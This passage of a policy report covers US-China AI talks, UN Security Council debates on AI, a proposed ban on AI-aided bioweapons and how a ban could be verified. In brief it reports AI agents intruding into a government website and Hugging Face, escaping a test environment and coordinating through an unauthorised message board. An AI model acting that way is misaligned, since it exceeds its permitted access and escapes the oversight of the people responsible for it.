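| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent, in an interview |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents, and a dialogue in November | Both governments, in written statements |
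| Washington, September | A memorandum on crisis communications between the armed forces, which the two sides agreed to sign | China's foreign ministry, in its written statement |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview |

Bessent's account may well be accurate, but a government can deny or reinterpret an official's interview more easily than its own written statement. The Shenzhen understanding also applies only to the two countries' armed forces, so it would do nothing about terrorists or criminals.

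### What became of the protocol

ABC News' account of the September statements does not mention the protocol on non-state actors. Neither does the account of Bessent's 10 November speech in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In that speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could be the same project under another name, or the governments could have dropped the original aim.

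Testing only shows a government what a model can do. To keep the model from criminals, someone must also decide who may use it, protect its weights from theft and decide whether to publish them. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their models, so a serious protocol would have to deal with open weights.

The incident channel, by contrast, is for use after something has gone wrong. On 23 September, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). If an American company's agent did this to a Chinese ministry, a quick call from Washington might prevent retaliation. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and the company might not immediately know that its agent was responsible. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility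 for the Hugging Face intrusion five days after the victim announced it, and a company might take longer to recognise its own agent in a foreign network.

If criminals carried out an attack, the channel would mostly let one government tell the other that it was not responsible, and the other would need a reason to believe the denial.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also had a tariff truce to settle there.

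### Technical exchange or mutual limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest. In their plan, government specialists from both countries would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce a short list of risks:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

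Neither side would have to make concessions, because each would adopt only the measures it found useful for its own reasons, as Biden and Xi had done over nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. The two governments would discuss how to make open-weight models safer, but the US would not press China to stop publishing them, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. MacCarthy and Schonander also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, to avoid repeating the Geneva mismatch.

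Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should aim for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but suggests that the two governments define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, theft of models and use by non-state actors.

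The argument for mutual limits is strongest where an attacker can choose between the two countries' models, because it is then not enough for each country to do what suits it. If safeguards on American models stop 90% of would-be attackers and safeguards on equally capable Chinese models stop 20%, the two together stop at most 20% of attackers who can try both, since an attacker fails only if both models refuse. Only better Chinese safeguards could raise that ceiling.

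A binding limit would need a way to check compliance, though, and the two governments trust each other very little. David Edelman, another former American official, says in the Brookings podcast that an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts has lasted seven years because of shared interests rather than trust. He has heard Chinese participants worry that non-state actors could use AI for bioterrorism. Exchanging methods is therefore a sensible first step. It could improve the weaker safeguards in the example if developers adopted what their governments learned, but each country would still be free to publish a dangerous model.

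### The Security Council takes up AI

Britain called the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The United States called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025. Members also met informally, for instance in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation.

The spread of weapons was one of many topics at these meetings. In its summary of the December 2024 session, Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) lists AI-enabled cyberattacks alongside autonomous weapons and global inequality. In 2025 Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

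France called a Security Council meeting for 23 September 2026. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This concern about proliferation is close to the Council's existing work under Resolution 1540. The meeting was the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control.

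Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, was one of four outsiders who spoke to the Security Council. He said that companies' AI agents had recently taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings as marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and a common way to report one.

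OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring what models can do. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and experts could share newly found vulnerabilities.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face worried more about who has powerful AI than about how powerful it is. He wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents do, and argued for more open-source AI. An agreement that limited capable models to approved users could have left his company without the Chinese open-weight model it used to investigate the July intrusion.

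According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that let states assess frontier models and verify commitments, and common standards for testing models, with a way to notify other countries of serious incidents.

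### Where the five permanent members stood

France wanted the most from the United Nations. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and urged states to write rules together within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that governments could not leave the problem to them. He promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

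The United States opposed new global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global structure. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance".

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for firm action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs, and for humans to keep the final decision in military uses, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance and objected to exclusive groups of countries. He also encouraged open-source development, which makes it hard to keep capable models from terrorists.

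According to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Russia's deputy ambassador agreed on human control but wanted each state to decide its own controls. He said any dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and intergovernmental. Edelman explains that "intergovernmental" in UN usage generally means that companies and civil society are not invited, so on that reading the talks Russia wants would exclude AI developers.

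All five permanent members of the Security Council could probably accept a statement that terrorists should not use AI to make weapons, but they disagreed about whether an international body should do anything about it.

Even a willing Council would have trouble acting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026). The Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI and was designed for threats from actors it can identify. The permanent members would have to agree to a new subsidiary body, and they do not. The paper recommends smaller changes, such as regular briefings on AI and more use of the Council's existing expert groups. It also recommends that the Council clarify when AI might contribute to a "threat to the peace", the finding that allows it to impose binding measures.

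The Council discussed new technology again on 24 November, in a debate on resolving conflicts. Fu said that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or escalate conflicts, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

### What a ban on AI-made biological weapons would add

Read literally, Amodei's proposed ban would forbid what is already illegal for almost every state. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) covers weapons made with AI's help, and both Article IV of the convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 require governments to act against individuals or groups that try to make them.

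These rules do not cover a company that publishes a dangerous model without hostile intent, because a ban on using AI for weapons applies only to the attacker. A wider agreement could also cover suppliers, but would be harder to reach.

| Possible rule | What it would add to existing law | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| States may not use AI to develop biological weapons | Almost nothing for BWC members | Whether a state has a secret weapons programme |
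| States must stop others from doing so on their territory | Little beyond Article IV and Resolution 1540 | National laws and whether police enforce them |
| States must make developers test models and block dangerous help | A new duty on suppliers | Test results and safeguards |
| States must prevent the release of open-weight models above an agreed level of capability | A new limit on what companies may publish | The model's abilities, before release |

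Even the weakest version could be useful. It would show that rival governments can agree on something about AI, and a state that later refused stronger measures would have to explain why. It could also give diplomats a starting point for harder rules, since a government that has promised to prevent a certain use can reasonably ask others how they plan to prevent it.

A separate ban might also lead some governments to argue that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had not covered AI, and then to make the same argument about the next technology. Opponents of a cyber treaty raise a similar worry about existing international law. The ban's drafters could avoid this problem by stating that the BWC already applies to AI. Alternatively, the BWC's members could record that understanding at their 2027 review conference, which would require consensus but not a new treaty. Earlier conferences agreed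 in much the same way that Article I covers the use of biological weapons.

### How anyone could verify it

Amodei's second proposal, on assessing models and verifying commitments, would add more than the ban itself. Inspectors would examine the AI models themselves, whereas the American plan would use AI to check compliance with the BWC.

Inspectors could test a model without seeing its weights by sending dangerous requests to it on the developer's computers and counting how many it answered. If its safeguards failed on 1% of such requests, 300 test requests would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed on one in 10,000, inspectors would need about 30,000 requests for the same chance. Software can send that many in a day, but the result means little unless the requests resemble those a real attacker would make.

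The test questions would themselves be sensitive. A good set reveals which parts of weapons work its designers consider dangerous, so states might not want to share it with a rival or a large international staff. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so inspectors would have to measure these models' full abilities and then agree on what the scores mean.

None of these tests would detect a government that broke the ban. A state weapons programme could run a private copy of a model on its own computers, with no safeguards and no outside records. Inspectors would then have to look for the laboratory, a problem the BWC's members have failed to solve since the 1990s. Verification could help against non-state actors by showing whether companies take reasonable precautions, but it could do very little about states.

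Inspectors would also need an organisation to employ them. At a UN conference in Geneva, Edelman heard calls for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate. He found the idea clear and powerful but doubted that one organisation could handle so many concerns. Governments already struggle to keep up with AI, and international organisations may be slower still. Private companies invented and control most of the technology, which was never true of nuclear weapons.

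Of the proposal's parts, the ban adds least to the law, but it might get past American objections because it needs no new institution. Verification would add most, but it would probably need the kind of global structure that Kratsios rejected. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it already tests every model for dangerous capabilities and publishes its risk reports. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the result, since a rule that made every company do this would require fewer changes from it than from some of its rivals.

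### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly has separate bodies for the wider governance of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and two chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It presented its first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The dialogue was open to all 193 UN member states and to companies, researchers and civil society groups.

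Neither body is an arms-control forum. The dialogue's four themes were AI's opportunities and implications, unequal access to AI, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Weapons were not a separate theme, although in his opening speech Secretary-General António Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly deals with military AI in other meetings.

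But the risk that AI will help people make weapons does come up in the panel's work. One section of its report is partly about security, and participants at a Brookings discussion listed biosecurity and cyberattacks among the concerns that the report shares with the International AI Safety Report. In September, about two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The BWC's planned science mechanism would probably work much more slowly than the panel.

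The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising the evidence, so its usefulness for arms control depends on whether others act on its findings. Diplomats in the BWC and cyber talks could cite its work without waiting for their own experts, but they would still have to agree on what to do.

Participants may find it harder to keep the dialogue focused on security. In consultations before the July session, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. China was working on its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which 29 countries had signed up to create.

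The second session is due in New York in May 2027 and will draw on the panel's next annual report. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has not so far authorised any dialogue after that session.
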